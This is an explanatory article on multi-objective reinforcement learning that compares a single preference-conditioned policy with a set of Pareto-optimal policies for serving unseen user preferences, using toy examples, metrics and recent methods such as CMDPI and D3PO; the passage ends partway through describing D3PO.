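# One preference-conditioned policy or a set of Pareto-optimal policies: serving preferences not seen in training

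## What are the two designs, and what is an unseen preference?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as the program controlling a robot tries out actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each one. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to increase the total reward. The reward is a single number in standard reinforcement learning, while multi-objective reinforcement learning uses a separate number for each thing that people care about.

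*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a reservoir where storing water through winter and spring gives farmers enough to irrigate later but also raises the risk of a flood. An engineer could combine the two objectives into one reward by penalizing both floods and dry fields. But then the engineer has decided how much flood risk to accept for irrigation, a decision that belongs to the farmers and the people living on the shore. If they later change their minds, the agent needs retraining.

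The alternative is to leave the trade-off open until a user states it. The agent must then behave well for whatever trade-off the user states, including ones that never came up in training. The two main designs for this are a single policy that takes the user's priorities as an extra input and a set of separate policies from which each user gets one.

### Returns, dominance and weights

The formal model is a multi-objective Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. Only the reward function differs from the ordinary model: its output is a vector, with one entry per objective. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability to each action in each state, and its return vector is the total reward it earns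 on average, listed separately for each objective:

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathbf{r}_1 + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_2 + \gamma^2\,\mathbf{r}_3 + \cdots\big]$$

where $\mathbf{r}_t$ is the reward vector the agent receives at step $t$.

This example, which is small enough to solve by hand, has two objectives and no discounting. The agent first moves straight, left or right. Moving straight ends the episode with a return of 7 on each objective, written (7,7). After moving left or right, the agent moves once more, again left or right. Two lefts give (10,1), two rights give (1,10), and one of each, in either order, gives (2,2).

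With one objective, any two policies can be ranked. With two, often they cannot: (10,1) is better than (7,7) on the first objective and worse on the second. What remains is a partial order. One return vector dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

$$\mathbf{V} \succ \mathbf{V}' \iff V_i \ge V'_i \text{ for all } i \;\text{ and }\; V_j > V'_j \text{ for some } j$$

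So (7,7) dominates (2,2). Neither (10,1) nor (1,10) dominates (2,2), because each has a 1 where (2,2) has a 2. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no achievable return vector dominates its own, and the return vectors of all such policies form the Pareto front. If the agent is not allowed to randomise, the front here consists of (10,1), (7,7) and (1,10). Papers differ slightly in how they define dominance. In *MODULI*, a paper on learning from recorded data, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) count a result as dominated only if another beats it on every objective. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use the definition above, as does most of the field.

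Dominance rules out the bad options and then stops. To choose among the rest, someone has to say how much each objective matters. The usual device is a preference vector $\mathbf{w}$: non-negative weights, one per objective, that sum to one. The user's utility is then the weighted sum of the return vector,

$$u_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{V}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V} = \sum_i w_i V_i$$

With two objectives a single number $w$, the weight on objective 1, says everything, since objective 2 gets $1-w$.

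| Route | Return vector | Utility at weight $w$ | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | (1,10) | $10-9w$ | $w < 1/3$ |
| Straight | (7,7) | $7$ | $1/3 < w < 2/3$ |
| Left, left | (10,1) | $1+9w$ | $w > 2/3$ |
| Left-right or right-left | (2,2) | $2$ | never |

The switching points come from setting neighbouring utilities equal. Right-right beats straight when $10-9w > 7$, which means $w < 1/3$. Left-left beats straight when $1+9w > 7$, which means $w > 2/3$. At exactly $w = 1/3$, the user is indifferent between (1,10), (7,7) and any random mixture of them. The best return vector is (1,10) just below that weight and (7,7) just above it, with nothing in between. Kubo and colleagues regard this as a problem for weighted sums, because the learning target can be ambiguous at one weight and change abruptly at the next.

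A set of policies that contains a best one for every preference vector is a convex coverage set. In the toy problem, this set needs all three undominated routes, but in other problems it can be smaller than the Pareto front. Suppose that going straight gave only (5,5). No other fixed route would dominate it, yet no user would choose it by weighted sum, because at every $w$ one of the two extreme routes gives at least 5.5. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, show such a point in a concave part of the Pareto front, outside the convex coverage set.

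Such a missing point matters less if the agent may randomise. An agent that chooses its first move by coin flip and then repeats that move averages (5.5,5.5), which dominates (5,5). Hayes and colleagues note more generally that, when random policies are acceptable, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set are enough to rebuild the entire Pareto front, and that a finite convex coverage set always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. They add that randomising is not always acceptable. Patients, for example, would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

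Weighted sums cannot represent some people's preferences. For example, no pair of weights describes someone who insists on at least 4 on each objective and is indifferent beyond that. But a weighted sum is exactly right if the objectives are goods that trade at market prices. Most of the work on the two designs accepts the limits of weighted sums because weights are simple to state and compute with.

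### From training to the user's request

A conditioned policy is one network that takes the preference vector as an input. It is written $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ for a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$. Yang and colleagues distinguish a learning phase, which is meant to cover all preferences, from an adaptation phase, in which a person supplies weights and the network acts on them. During learning, a fresh preference vector is usually drawn for each episode, and the agent's behaviour is judged by those weights. After that, the parameters stay fixed and only the input changes. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), a recent example, steers a humanoid robot controller in this way. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026), De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues give the main reason for sharing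 one network, which is that good policies for similar weights often have a lot in common, so training them separately means learning much the same behaviour twice. They also point out that the user can change the weights mid-episode.

The policy-set design uses separate policies. *Efficient Discovery of Pareto Front for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) starts with a few policies, each trained with its own fixed weights on the objectives. It then further trains the policies next to sparse parts of the Pareto front, improving one objective while keeping the others above set minimums, which fills some of the gaps. Every policy is stored with its measured return vector, and its training weights are no longer needed. When a user supplies a preference vector, a selection rule uses it to compute the utility of each stored return vector and selects the policy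 with the highest utility.

In the toy problem, a user with $w = 0.8$ should get left-left. A well-trained conditioned policy receives 0.8 as input and goes left twice. With a policy set that holds the three good routes, the system computes the user's utility for each (2.8 for right-right, 7 for straight and 8.2 for left-left) and picks left-left. The choice between the designs matters when training is imperfect, because perfect training would give the user the same result from both. A convenient measure of the harm to a user is the utility loss, which is the best achievable utility for that user minus the utility the user gets.

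The term "single-policy" can mean two different things. Yang and colleagues reserve it for methods that find one policy for one preference known in advance. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use it for the conditioned design, which is meant for preferences not known in advance.

### Three senses of "unseen"

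Taken literally, an unseen preference is a preference vector that was not used in training. The claim that a method handles unseen preferences can mean quite different things in different papers, and some of these are much easier to achieve than others.

The mildest kind of unseen preference is a weight vector that lies between trained ones. For their two-objective tasks, Liu and colleagues train the initial policies on six preference vectors, from [0,1] to [1,0] in steps of 0.2, and evaluate on 101, in steps of 0.01. Ninety-five of the test preferences are therefore new, and each lies between two trained ones. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) write the weights into a language model's prompt, train on a finite list of preference vectors and report that the model also works for others. If the training list includes, for each objective, the vector that puts all the weight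 on it, every possible preference is a weighted average of trained ones. If training instead draws weights at random from the whole range, almost every user's preference is literally unseen, but hardly any is far from one used in training.

A user whose preference lies between the trained ones may still get a suboptimal policy. Suppose the training weights in the toy problem are $w = 0$, 0.5 and 1, and a user has $w = 0.3$. The nearest trained weight is 0.5, where straight is best, but right-right gives this user a utility of 7.3, against 7 for straight. Treating the user like the nearest neighbour loses only 0.3, but the three training weights alone are not enough to locate the point where the best policy changes.

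Weights outside the trained region are a harder case. If training covered only $w$ from 0.4 to 0.6, straight was always the best route, so the agent had no reason to learn another. A user at 0.9 then gets 7 from an agent that goes straight, when left-left would give 9.1. Training can easily be this narrow when the agent learns from recorded behaviour, because the people or programs that produced the records may have had a narrow range of priorities. Yuan and colleagues test on two kinds of incomplete dataset, "Shattered" ones with holes in the range of preferences and "Narrow" ones with the ends missing. They count both as out-of-distribution. A hole has trained weights on either side, so it belongs with the milder case, but a wide enough hole can be as difficult as a missing end. Kubo and colleagues deliberately leave out a region by training on preference vectors that give every objective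 at least a small minimum weight, which excludes users who care about only one objective.

A user may also care about something that no objective measures. Suppose the right-hand route in the toy problem runs past a bedroom window and wakes the neighbours. A user who minds this can't express it, because the preference vector has only two entries and neither represents noise. Lowering the weight on objective 2 would steer the agent away from the right-hand route, but it would misstate how much the user cares about objective 2.

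Neither design handles this. The conditioned policy has no input for the missing concern, and the stored return vectors have no entry for it, so the selection rule can't take it into account. The failure also doesn't show up in the measured utility loss, which is zero for the user at $w = 0.2$ even though right-right causes an argument with the neighbours. Fixing this requires adding an objective and some way of learning it. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (2018) deals with a similar setting, in which one objective is missing from the rewards the agent observes and has to be learned from expert demonstrations. That requires someone who has noticed the gap and can demonstrate the right behaviour. Complete lists of objectives are also hard to write. Hayes and colleagues cite an analysis of military purchasing with about seventeen objectives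 for buying a single tank.

### Scoring a set of results

Comparing two training methods means comparing two sets of return vectors, and three measures are standard. Write $\mathcal{F}$ for the set of results.

Hypervolume is the volume of objective space that the results dominate, measured from a fixed reference point $\mathbf{r}$ that is worse than all of them. With two objectives, it is the area of the union of rectangles that each have $\mathbf{r}$ and one result at opposite corners.

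$$\mathrm{HV}(\mathcal{F};\mathbf{r}) = \mathrm{Vol}\Big(\bigcup_{\mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{F}}[\mathbf{r},\mathbf{v}]\Big)$$

Expected utility is the average, over many users, of the utility each would get from the best result in the set:

$$\mathrm{EU}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{v}\Big]$$

Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring results, so a lower value means a denser set. It is calculated by sorting the results' values on each objective, adding up the squared differences between adjacent values across all objectives, and dividing by the number of results minus one.

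$$\mathrm{SP}(\mathcal{F}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|-1}\sum_{j}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{F}|-1}\big(\tilde{F}_j(i)-\tilde{F}_j(i+1)\big)^2$$

Here $\tilde{F}_j(i)$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for objective $j$. For the toy problem, with the reference point at (0,0) and all values of $w$ equally common, the numbers are:

| Set of results | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
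| (1,10), (7,7), (10,1) | 55 | 8 | 45 |
| (7,7) alone | 49 | 7 | undefined |
| (1,10), (10,1) | 19 | 7.75 | 162 |

The full set scores highest, as it should. The single compromise scores far better than the pair of extremes by hypervolume, but worse by expected utility. De las Heras Molins and colleagues note that hypervolume is biased towards the middle of the objective space, and this result is an example. The hypervolume ranking also reverses if the reference point is moved to (−10,−10), where the pair of extremes scores 319 and the compromise 289. Hayes and colleagues dislike hypervolume for the related reason that a given gain in it corresponds to nothing a user would recognise, and they recommend measures based on utility.

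A set of policies can get a good sparsity score while serving only a narrow range of preferences. Suppose a set contains the straight route and a policy that goes straight 29 times in 30 and left twice otherwise. Their return vectors are (7,7) and (7.1,6.8), so the sparsity is 0.05. That is far better than 45, but the set offers almost nothing to anyone with preferences at either extreme. Liu and colleagues report that, in practice too, a method that finds only a few similar solutions can get an excellent sparsity score. Sparsity therefore means little unless it is reported with one of the other two measures.

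Expected utility has a catch that bears directly on the comparison of the two designs. The formula contains a maximum, so it assumes that each user ends up with the best result in the set. For a policy set this is fair, provided that the stored measurements are accurate, since the selection rule takes exactly that maximum. A conditioned policy has no such step. Its user gets whatever the network does when given $\mathbf{w}$, and the matching formula is

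$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\big[\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\mathbf{w}}}\big]$$

where $\pi_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the conditioned policy with $\mathbf{w}$ as its input. Imagine a network that has the two extremes swapped, going left twice for users below 1/3 and right twice for users above 2/3. It still produces all three good results, so its hypervolume is 55, its sparsity 45 and its expected utility, by the formula with the maximum, 8. What its users actually receive averages 4. Bonin and colleagues score conditioned policies by the delivered version for this reason or one close to it, and Liu and colleagues likewise run the conditioned policies at each test preference and use the results of those runs.

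## Why can a conditioned policy return a dominated result?

A conditioned policy computes its behaviour when a user supplies a preference, so quite possibly nobody has measured the result for a new user's preference. Liu and colleagues warn that such policies "may yield dominated solutions for unseen preferences". This can happen because training corrects the network only at the preferences it samples. For other preferences, the network usually blends the behaviours it learned for similar ones, and blending two good behaviours can produce a bad one.

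### The training loop

Envelope Q-learning, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the usual historical model. Its network takes a state and a preference vector and outputs a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$ for each action. This is a prediction of the total reward on each objective if the agent takes action $a$ now and then acts in the best way for a user with weights $\mathbf{w}$. Training repeats five steps:

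1. At the start of an episode, the algorithm draws a preference vector from a fixed distribution.
2. In each state, the agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted utility $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}$, and now and then a random one, so that it keeps exploring.
3. The algorithm stores the state, the action, the reward vector and the next state in a buffer.
4. For an update, it takes a batch of these records, draws a fresh batch of preference vectors and pairs every record with every preference.
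5. For each pair, it computes a target and adjusts the network's parameters to bring the prediction closer to it.

The pairing in step 4 is valid because a preference affects what the agent does but not how the environment responds, so one recorded move is informative for every user. Some methods don't use this. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that CAPQL, a conditioned method from 2023, uses data collected under one preference to train only for that preference.

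The target in step 5 is the reward just received plus a discounted prediction for the next state $s'$:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'} \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}(s',a,\mathbf{w}')$$

Ordinary Q-learning maximises only over actions. The added maximum over $\mathbf{w}'$ is the "envelope", and it lets an update for one user draw on a prediction that the network made for another. In the toy problem, going straight gives (7,7), two lefts give (10,1), two rights give (1,10), and one left and one right give (2,2). Suppose the agent has moved left once. With $w=0.9$ as input, the network already predicts (10,1) for a second left, but with $w=0.7$ it still predicts (2,2) for either move. An update for $w=0.7$ that used only the predictions for $w=0.7$ would value this state at 2. The envelope update uses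 (10,1), which is worth 7.3 to this user.

The network then minimises an error averaged over states, actions and preferences:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,\mathbf{w}}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,\lVert \mathbf{y}-\mathbf{Q}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\big|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{Q}\big|\Big]$$

Yang and colleagues raise $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 during training because each term is hard to minimise alone. The best results are many separate points, so the first term has many local minima. The second term is too flat, since many different vectors have the same utility.

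Many later methods add a second network, the actor, which takes the state and the preference and outputs action probabilities directly. But *One Policy, Many Styles* still follows the basic pattern seven years later.

### What the convergence proof assumes

Yang and colleagues prove that an exact version of their update converges. They measure the distance between two sets of predictions by the largest disagreement about utility anywhere:

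$$d(\mathbf{Q},\mathbf{Q}') = \sup_{s,a,\mathbf{w}} \big|\mathbf{w}^{\top}\big(\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})-\mathbf{Q}'(s,a,\mathbf{w})\big)\big|$$

Updating every state, action and preference at once multiplies this distance by at most $\gamma$, which is below 1. With repeated updates, the predicted utilities therefore converge to the correct ones for all preferences.

The result covers all preferences because the update applies to all of them. Real training updates only a sample, so Yang and colleagues add the assumption that training updates every preference infinitely often, and they rely on the redrawing in step 4 to satisfy it. No actual run can satisfy this assumption, because there are infinitely many preferences and only finitely many updates. Almost every preference is never updated, and its predictions change only because they share parameters with the predictions for sampled preferences.

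A network also can't carry out the update exactly. For single-objective Q-learning, Yang and colleagues note that if each round leaves the network within $\varepsilon$ of the exact update for every state and action, the final error is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, an error of 0.05 per round allows a final error of up to 5. To use this bound for a conditioned network, one would also have to know that the error is within $\varepsilon$ at every preference, which is uncertain for preferences not seen in training.

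In practice, conditioned networks often generalise well. Yang and colleagues tested theirs on a binary tree with six objectives and 64 leaves, each the best destination for some preference. Over random preferences, the agent's utility was on average 0.6% below the best achievable. Results were worse with 128 leaves. But an average doesn't show whether a few users got something far worse.

The same is true of averages in training. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, write the standard goal for a conditioned policy as

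$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\big[\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{V}^{\pi_{\theta}(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})}\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $p$ is a distribution over preferences that the designer fixes in advance. A flexible enough network that truly reached this maximum would serve practically everyone, provided that $p$ gave some probability to every region. But a network that falls slightly short may have put the whole shortfall in one place. Suppose a policy for the toy problem is optimal except in a band of preferences 0.02 wide, where users lose 3.25 each. If $p$ is uniform, average utility drops from 8 to about 7.94, which is easy to miss in noisy training. If $p$ never samples the band, the measured drop is zero.

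Lee and colleagues found that the choice of $p$ matters a great deal for language models. Sampling mostly balanced weights was good enough for trading off harmlessness against helpfulness, but it made the front collapse for humour against helpfulness. Sampling near the extremes restored that front. The regions that need more samples depend on the objectives, and designers don't know which regions these are before training.

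They also show that if one conditioned policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable utility at every preference, its results are close to Pareto-optimal wherever all the weights are positive. Suppose another achievable result is at least as good on every objective and better by $x$ on objective $i$. It would raise the user's utility by at least $w_i x$, which can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so $x$ is at most $\varepsilon/w_i$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the possible improvement is at most 0.2 for a weight of 0.5 but could be as large as 10 for a weight of 0.01.

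When an objective has a weight of exactly zero, a result can fall short on it by any amount without losing utility. A user with $w=1$ would get full utility from a result of (10,0), if there were one, even though (10,1) dominates it. This problem is minor, and giving every objective at least a small weight prevents it. The more serious failures happen in the middle of the weight range.

### Asking for a preference between two trained ones

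Suppose training in the toy problem uses only $w=0.2$ and $w=0.8$. At 0.2 the best route is right twice, and at 0.8 it is left twice. Going straight is never best, so a well-trained actor gives it a probability near zero at both. Now suppose that, between these two preferences, the actor's chance of moving left rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and is the same at both steps. A new user asks for $w=0.5$. The agent moves left or right with equal chance at each step, so each of the four sequences comes up a quarter of the time:

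$$\tfrac14(10,1)+\tfrac14(1,10)+\tfrac12(2,2)=(3.75,\,3.75)$$

Going straight would have given (7,7), which is much better on both objectives. More generally, a policy that moves left with probability $q$ at each step has the return vector $\big(7q^2+2q+1,\;7(1-q)^2+2(1-q)+1\big)$.

| User's $w$ | Chance of left at each step | Return vector | Utility received | Best achievable utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
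| 0.2 (trained) | 0 | (1, 10) | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | (1.5, 7.5) | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | (2.4, 5.4) | 4.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (3.75, 3.75) | 3.75 | 7 |

The other half of the range mirrors this one. For all users with $w$ between about 0.32 and 0.68, (7,7) dominates the result, and these are almost exactly the users who should have gone straight. At $w=0.3$ no single route dominates the result, but a random choice between right-right and straight does. The policy is already optimal at both trained preferences, so more training on those two would not correct anything.

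The network could have gone straight at 0.5 and been equally consistent with the training. But a gradual change in the action probabilities is a reasonable guess at what a smooth network does between two points.

Randomness alone doesn't cause dominated results. If the agent tossed a coin once, at the start, and then went either straight or left twice, its average return would be (8.5,4). That lies on the line between (7,7) and (10,1), and no achievable result dominates it. A user at $w=2/3$ would lose no utility, because both routes are worth 7 at that weight. A user at $w=0.6$ would get 6.7 instead of 7, a small loss even though the result isn't dominated.

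The blend at $w=0.5$ differs from this in two ways. First, it mixes right-right with left-left, which are not neighbours on the front because straight lies between them. Even with a single coin toss, that mixture averages only (5.5,5.5), and skipping the neighbour lowers each objective by 1.5. Second, the agent tosses again at the second step, so half of its attempts end in (2,2), which no preference would favour. This lowers the average by another 1.75 on each objective.

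Envelope Q-learning would avoid this particular failure because its network predicts return vectors, and the agent applies the preference weights in a separate step. The correct predictions for the first move are the same at both trained preferences: (10,1) for left, (7,7) for straight and (1,10) for right. If the network also predicts these vectors at a preference of 0.5, their utilities are 5.5, 7 and 5.5, and the agent goes straight.

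Blending predictions can also lead to a dominated result. Suppose the three routes are behind a door, and next to the door is an exit that returns (6,6). The correct prediction for the door is (1,10) at $w=0.2$ and (10,1) at $w=0.8$. If the prediction at $w=0.5$ is the average of these, (5.5,5.5), the exit appears to be worth more than the door, 6 against 5.5. The agent then takes the exit, although it could have gone through the door and reached (7,7).

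### Jumps, ties and smooth networks

The problem comes from the shape of the set of achievable return vectors, which is a polygon when randomised policies are included. A user's weights set the slope of a straight line, and the best result is the last point of the polygon that the line touches as it moves outwards. That point is nearly always a corner. If the weights change a little, the line tilts but usually still touches the same corner, so the best return vector stays the same. At certain slopes the line lies along an edge, and every point on that edge ties for best. A slight further tilt moves the best result to the next corner. In the toy problem, these ties occur at $w=1/3$ and $w=2/3$.

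A neural network's output normally changes gradually as its input changes. If an actor's probabilities vary continuously with $w$, so does its expected return, so the actor can't reproduce a jump from one corner to the next. It has to cross over some range of preferences, and most users in that range will get less than the best result for them. Their results stay on the front if the actor crosses along the edge, as with the single coin toss between straight and left-left, but are dominated if it cuts through the inside of the polygon. Training on more preferences near the jump can narrow the range, but a continuous actor can't eliminate it.

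Ties also cause difficulty. At $w=1/3$, (1,10) and (7,7) tie, so small errors decide which one an update uses as its target. The distance in Yang and colleagues' proof treats the two as identical. This is reasonable for the user, who values them equally, but it doesn't make training more stable.

Kubo and colleagues show the clustering at corners in a problem with four states and two actions, small enough to solve exactly. They computed the best policy for each of 100 evenly spaced preference vectors. The weighted-sum solutions landed only on the corners of the front. CAPQL, which adds a bonus for random behaviour, also reached points between the corners, but its results matched the true front less accurately as they became more densely spread.

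The corners are enough for people whose utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. The jumps between corners still matter, because a single smooth network has to learn them.

### A utility whose best result moves gradually

Kubo and colleagues deal with the jumps by changing the utility. They use the smooth Tchebycheff function, which judges a result by how far it falls short of an ideal:

$$u_{\mathbf{w}}(\mathbf{V}) = -\tau \log \sum_{k} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_k\,(I_k-V_k)}{\tau}\right)$$

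Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the utopia point, whose value on each objective is at least as high as the best achievable one, and $\tau$ is a positive smoothing parameter. When $\tau$ is very small, the formula is close to $-\max_k w_k(I_k-V_k)$, so the user's satisfaction is approximately determined by the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from the utopia point.

The difference is visible in the toy problem, with the utopia point at (10,10), a very small $\tau$ and random choices allowed:

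| $w$ | Best result, weighted sum | Best result, Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| 0.6 | (7, 7) | (7.4, 6.1) |
| 0.7 | (10, 1) | (7.9, 5.2) |
| 0.8 | (10, 1) | (8.5, 4) |
| 0.9 | (10, 1) | (9.2, 2.6) |

The values in the weighted-sum column jump once, while those in the Tchebycheff column move gradually along the edge from (7,7) towards (10,1) as the agent increasingly goes left twice instead of straight.

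Kubo and colleagues prove that this holds for all problems with finitely many states and actions when all weights are positive. Each preference has exactly one best return vector, which is Pareto-optimal. Every Pareto-optimal return vector is also the best one for some preference, so trying all preferences traces out the whole front. The proof that there is only one best vector uses the fact that maximising $u$ is the same as minimising the sum of exponentials inside the logarithm. That sum curves upwards in every direction, so it has only one lowest point on a convex set like the polygon of achievable results.

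They also prove that the best return vector is Lipschitz continuous in the preference as long as every weight stays above some minimum $\delta$. This means that changing the preference by a distance $h$ moves the best return vector by at most $Ch$, where $C$ is a constant. The constant in their proof grows exponentially as $\tau$ shrinks, so for small $\tau$ the theorem rules out jumps but allows very fast changes.

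Tchebycheff scalarization gives some users a worse result. A user with $w=0.8$ whose utility is a weighted sum should get (10,1), which is worth 8.2 to them, but the Tchebycheff target is (8.5,4), which is worth 7.6. The same weights now represent a different preference, and whether that suits users depends on what they meant by their weights.

A policy can still return dominated results when its target changes gradually with the preference. Suppose the agent is again trained on $w=0.2$ and $w=0.8$, but now with Tchebycheff utility. At 0.2 it should go straight half the time and right twice otherwise, and at 0.8 it should go straight half the time and left twice otherwise. If it blends these at 0.5, with a coin toss for the second move as before, the return is about (5.4,5.4). Going straight still dominates this, though by much less than it dominated (3.75,3.75). Closing the rest of the gap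 requires more training preferences. As they get closer together, so do the correct results on either side of a new user's preference, whereas the results on either side of a jump stay far apart however densely one samples.

### CMDPI, from tables to networks

Similar return vectors can still come from very different policies, and blending those could again go wrong. Kubo and colleagues' algorithm, Concave Mirror Descent Policy Iteration or CMDPI, addresses this by changing the policy in small steps. For a given preference, it starts from a policy that gives every action some probability and repeats the following:

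1. Compute the return vector $\mathbf{V}$ of the current policy.
2. Calculate how much the utility would rise per unit of extra return on each objective. This is $g_k = w_k\,e_k/\sum_j e_j$, where $e_k=\exp(w_k(I_k-V_k)/\tau)$, so objectives with a large weighted shortfall count for more.
3. Use these numbers as temporary weights, which turns the reward vector into the single reward $\mathbf{g}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$.
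4. Improve the policy for that reward, with a penalty for departing from the current policy.

The last step has a simple solution in each state:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

where $Q$ is the value of an action under the temporary reward and the penalty, and a larger $\alpha$ means a smaller change. Because the rule multiplies the old probability, it can't revive an action whose probability is zero. That is why the starting policy must include them all. The actor in the worked failure, if it gave going straight a probability of exactly zero, could never recover (7,7) this way.

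CMDPI guarantees that after $k$ rounds the remaining gap in utility is at most a constant divided by $k$, so the return vector converges to the best one. The constant can be enormous because it contains the factor $1/(\tau(1-\gamma)^4)$, and $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ alone is a hundred million when $\gamma=0.99$. CMDPI also guarantees that after any finite number of rounds the action probabilities vary continuously with the preference, if those of the starting policy do. Kubo and colleagues note that earlier single-network methods typically assumed this property. Whether it holds in the limit of infinitely many rounds is an open question.

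Both guarantees apply to the tabular case, in which the algorithm stores a separate probability for every state and action and calculates everything exactly. No preference is unseen in that case, because one can run the algorithm again for any $\mathbf{w}$. The neural version uses one network for all preferences. It estimates the utopia point from the rewards collected so far and trains on an error averaged over randomly drawn preferences, as Envelope Q-learning did. Kubo and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for this version and that the approximation may introduce new kinds of failure.

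They tested it on eight discrete-action tasks, with two to six objectives each, from MO-Gymnasium, a standard collection of multi-objective problems. Each method trained for two million steps with eight random seeds. The table gives each method's average rank among the six, where 1 would mean it was best on every task.

| Method | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDPI | 1.75 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
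| PCSAC (smooth Tchebycheff without CMDPI's small steps) | 3.00 | 3.50 | 2.62 |
| PreCo (another conditioned method) | 3.75 | 3.38 | 4.75 |
| CAPQL | 4.12 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| C-MORL (Liu and colleagues' policy set) | 4.12 | 3.62 | 2.38 |
| Conditioned policy with weighted sums | 4.25 | 3.88 | 4.75 |

CMDPI has a clear lead in hypervolume, ranking first on three tasks, second on four and third on one. In expected utility, the methods are so close that their confidence intervals overlap. CMDPI was best on only one task by this measure, a version of a treasure-hunting game, and was the worst of the six methods on a lunar-landing task, scoring −8.6 against 12.4 for CAPQL. This is roughly what one would expect when a method trains for one kind of utility and is tested on another, but the results vary between tasks, so other factors matter too. Kubo and colleagues tested only PCSAC on tasks with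 continuous actions because the full CMDPI update was hard to keep stable.

These rankings don't show how often a user would get a dominated result. Hypervolume ignores dominated results. Kubo and colleagues in effect calculate expected utility by the formula with the maximum, even for conditioned policies. A conditioned policy that gave (3.75,3.75) to the user at $w=0.5$ would lose nothing on either measure, as long as some other input produced (7,7).

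## What goes wrong in training a conditioned policy, and can it be repaired?

The policy that returned (3.75,3.75) at $w=0.5$ was optimal at both of its training preferences, but in practice conditioned policies are often suboptimal even at theirs. Researchers have described four faults that can cause this or make it worse: the objectives require conflicting updates to the shared network, the network learns to ignore the preference input, training narrows to a small range of preferences, or the data lacks some preferences from the start.

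### Objectives that pull in opposite directions

Many conditioned policies are trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which collects a batch of experience and then makes several updates on it. The updates make an action more likely if it turned out better than the policy's average in that state, and less likely if it turned out worse. This difference is called the action's advantage, and a second network, the critic, predicts the average. With several objectives, an action has a separate advantage on each, and most methods combine these into a weighted sum before the update.

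In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) argue that combining the advantages so early destroys much of the information. In robot-control tasks, they measured each objective's gradient, the direction in which a change to the network's parameters raises that objective fastest. The gradients of two objectives opposed each other (were more than 90 degrees apart) in 36 to 53% of training steps. They also found that summing the weighted advantages cancelled out 60 to 65% of their total size.

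But a weighted sum should produce some of this cancellation. In the toy problem, a policy that nearly always goes straight has a return of (7,7). Going left twice gives (10,1), an advantage of +3 on objective 1 and −6 on objective 2. For a user with $w=0.5$, the weighted advantages are +1.5 and −3, which add up to −1.5. Two thirds of the total magnitude has cancelled, and the result is correct, because this user would lose 1.5 by going left twice.

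Opposed gradients can also be harmless, and frequent conflict between them may mean that training is going well. At the best policy for a fixed preference, no small change to the parameters raises utility, so the weighted gradients sum to zero. With two objectives, they must then point in exactly opposite directions, unless both are zero. Consistent with this, Ambadkar and colleagues report that the objectives often agree early in training, when a robot is learning basic skills such as staying upright, and conflict more as the policy approaches the Pareto front.

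Their method, D3PO, keeps the objectives apart for longer:

1. The critic has a separate output for each objective and predicts the unweighted return. It still receives the preference vector, because the policy's behaviour, and therefore its return, depends on it.
2. The algorithm calculates an advantage $A_i$ for each objective and rescales the advantages, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't drown out the rest.
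3. It applies PPO's clipping rule to each objective separately.
4. Only then does it multiply the results by the user's weights and add them up.

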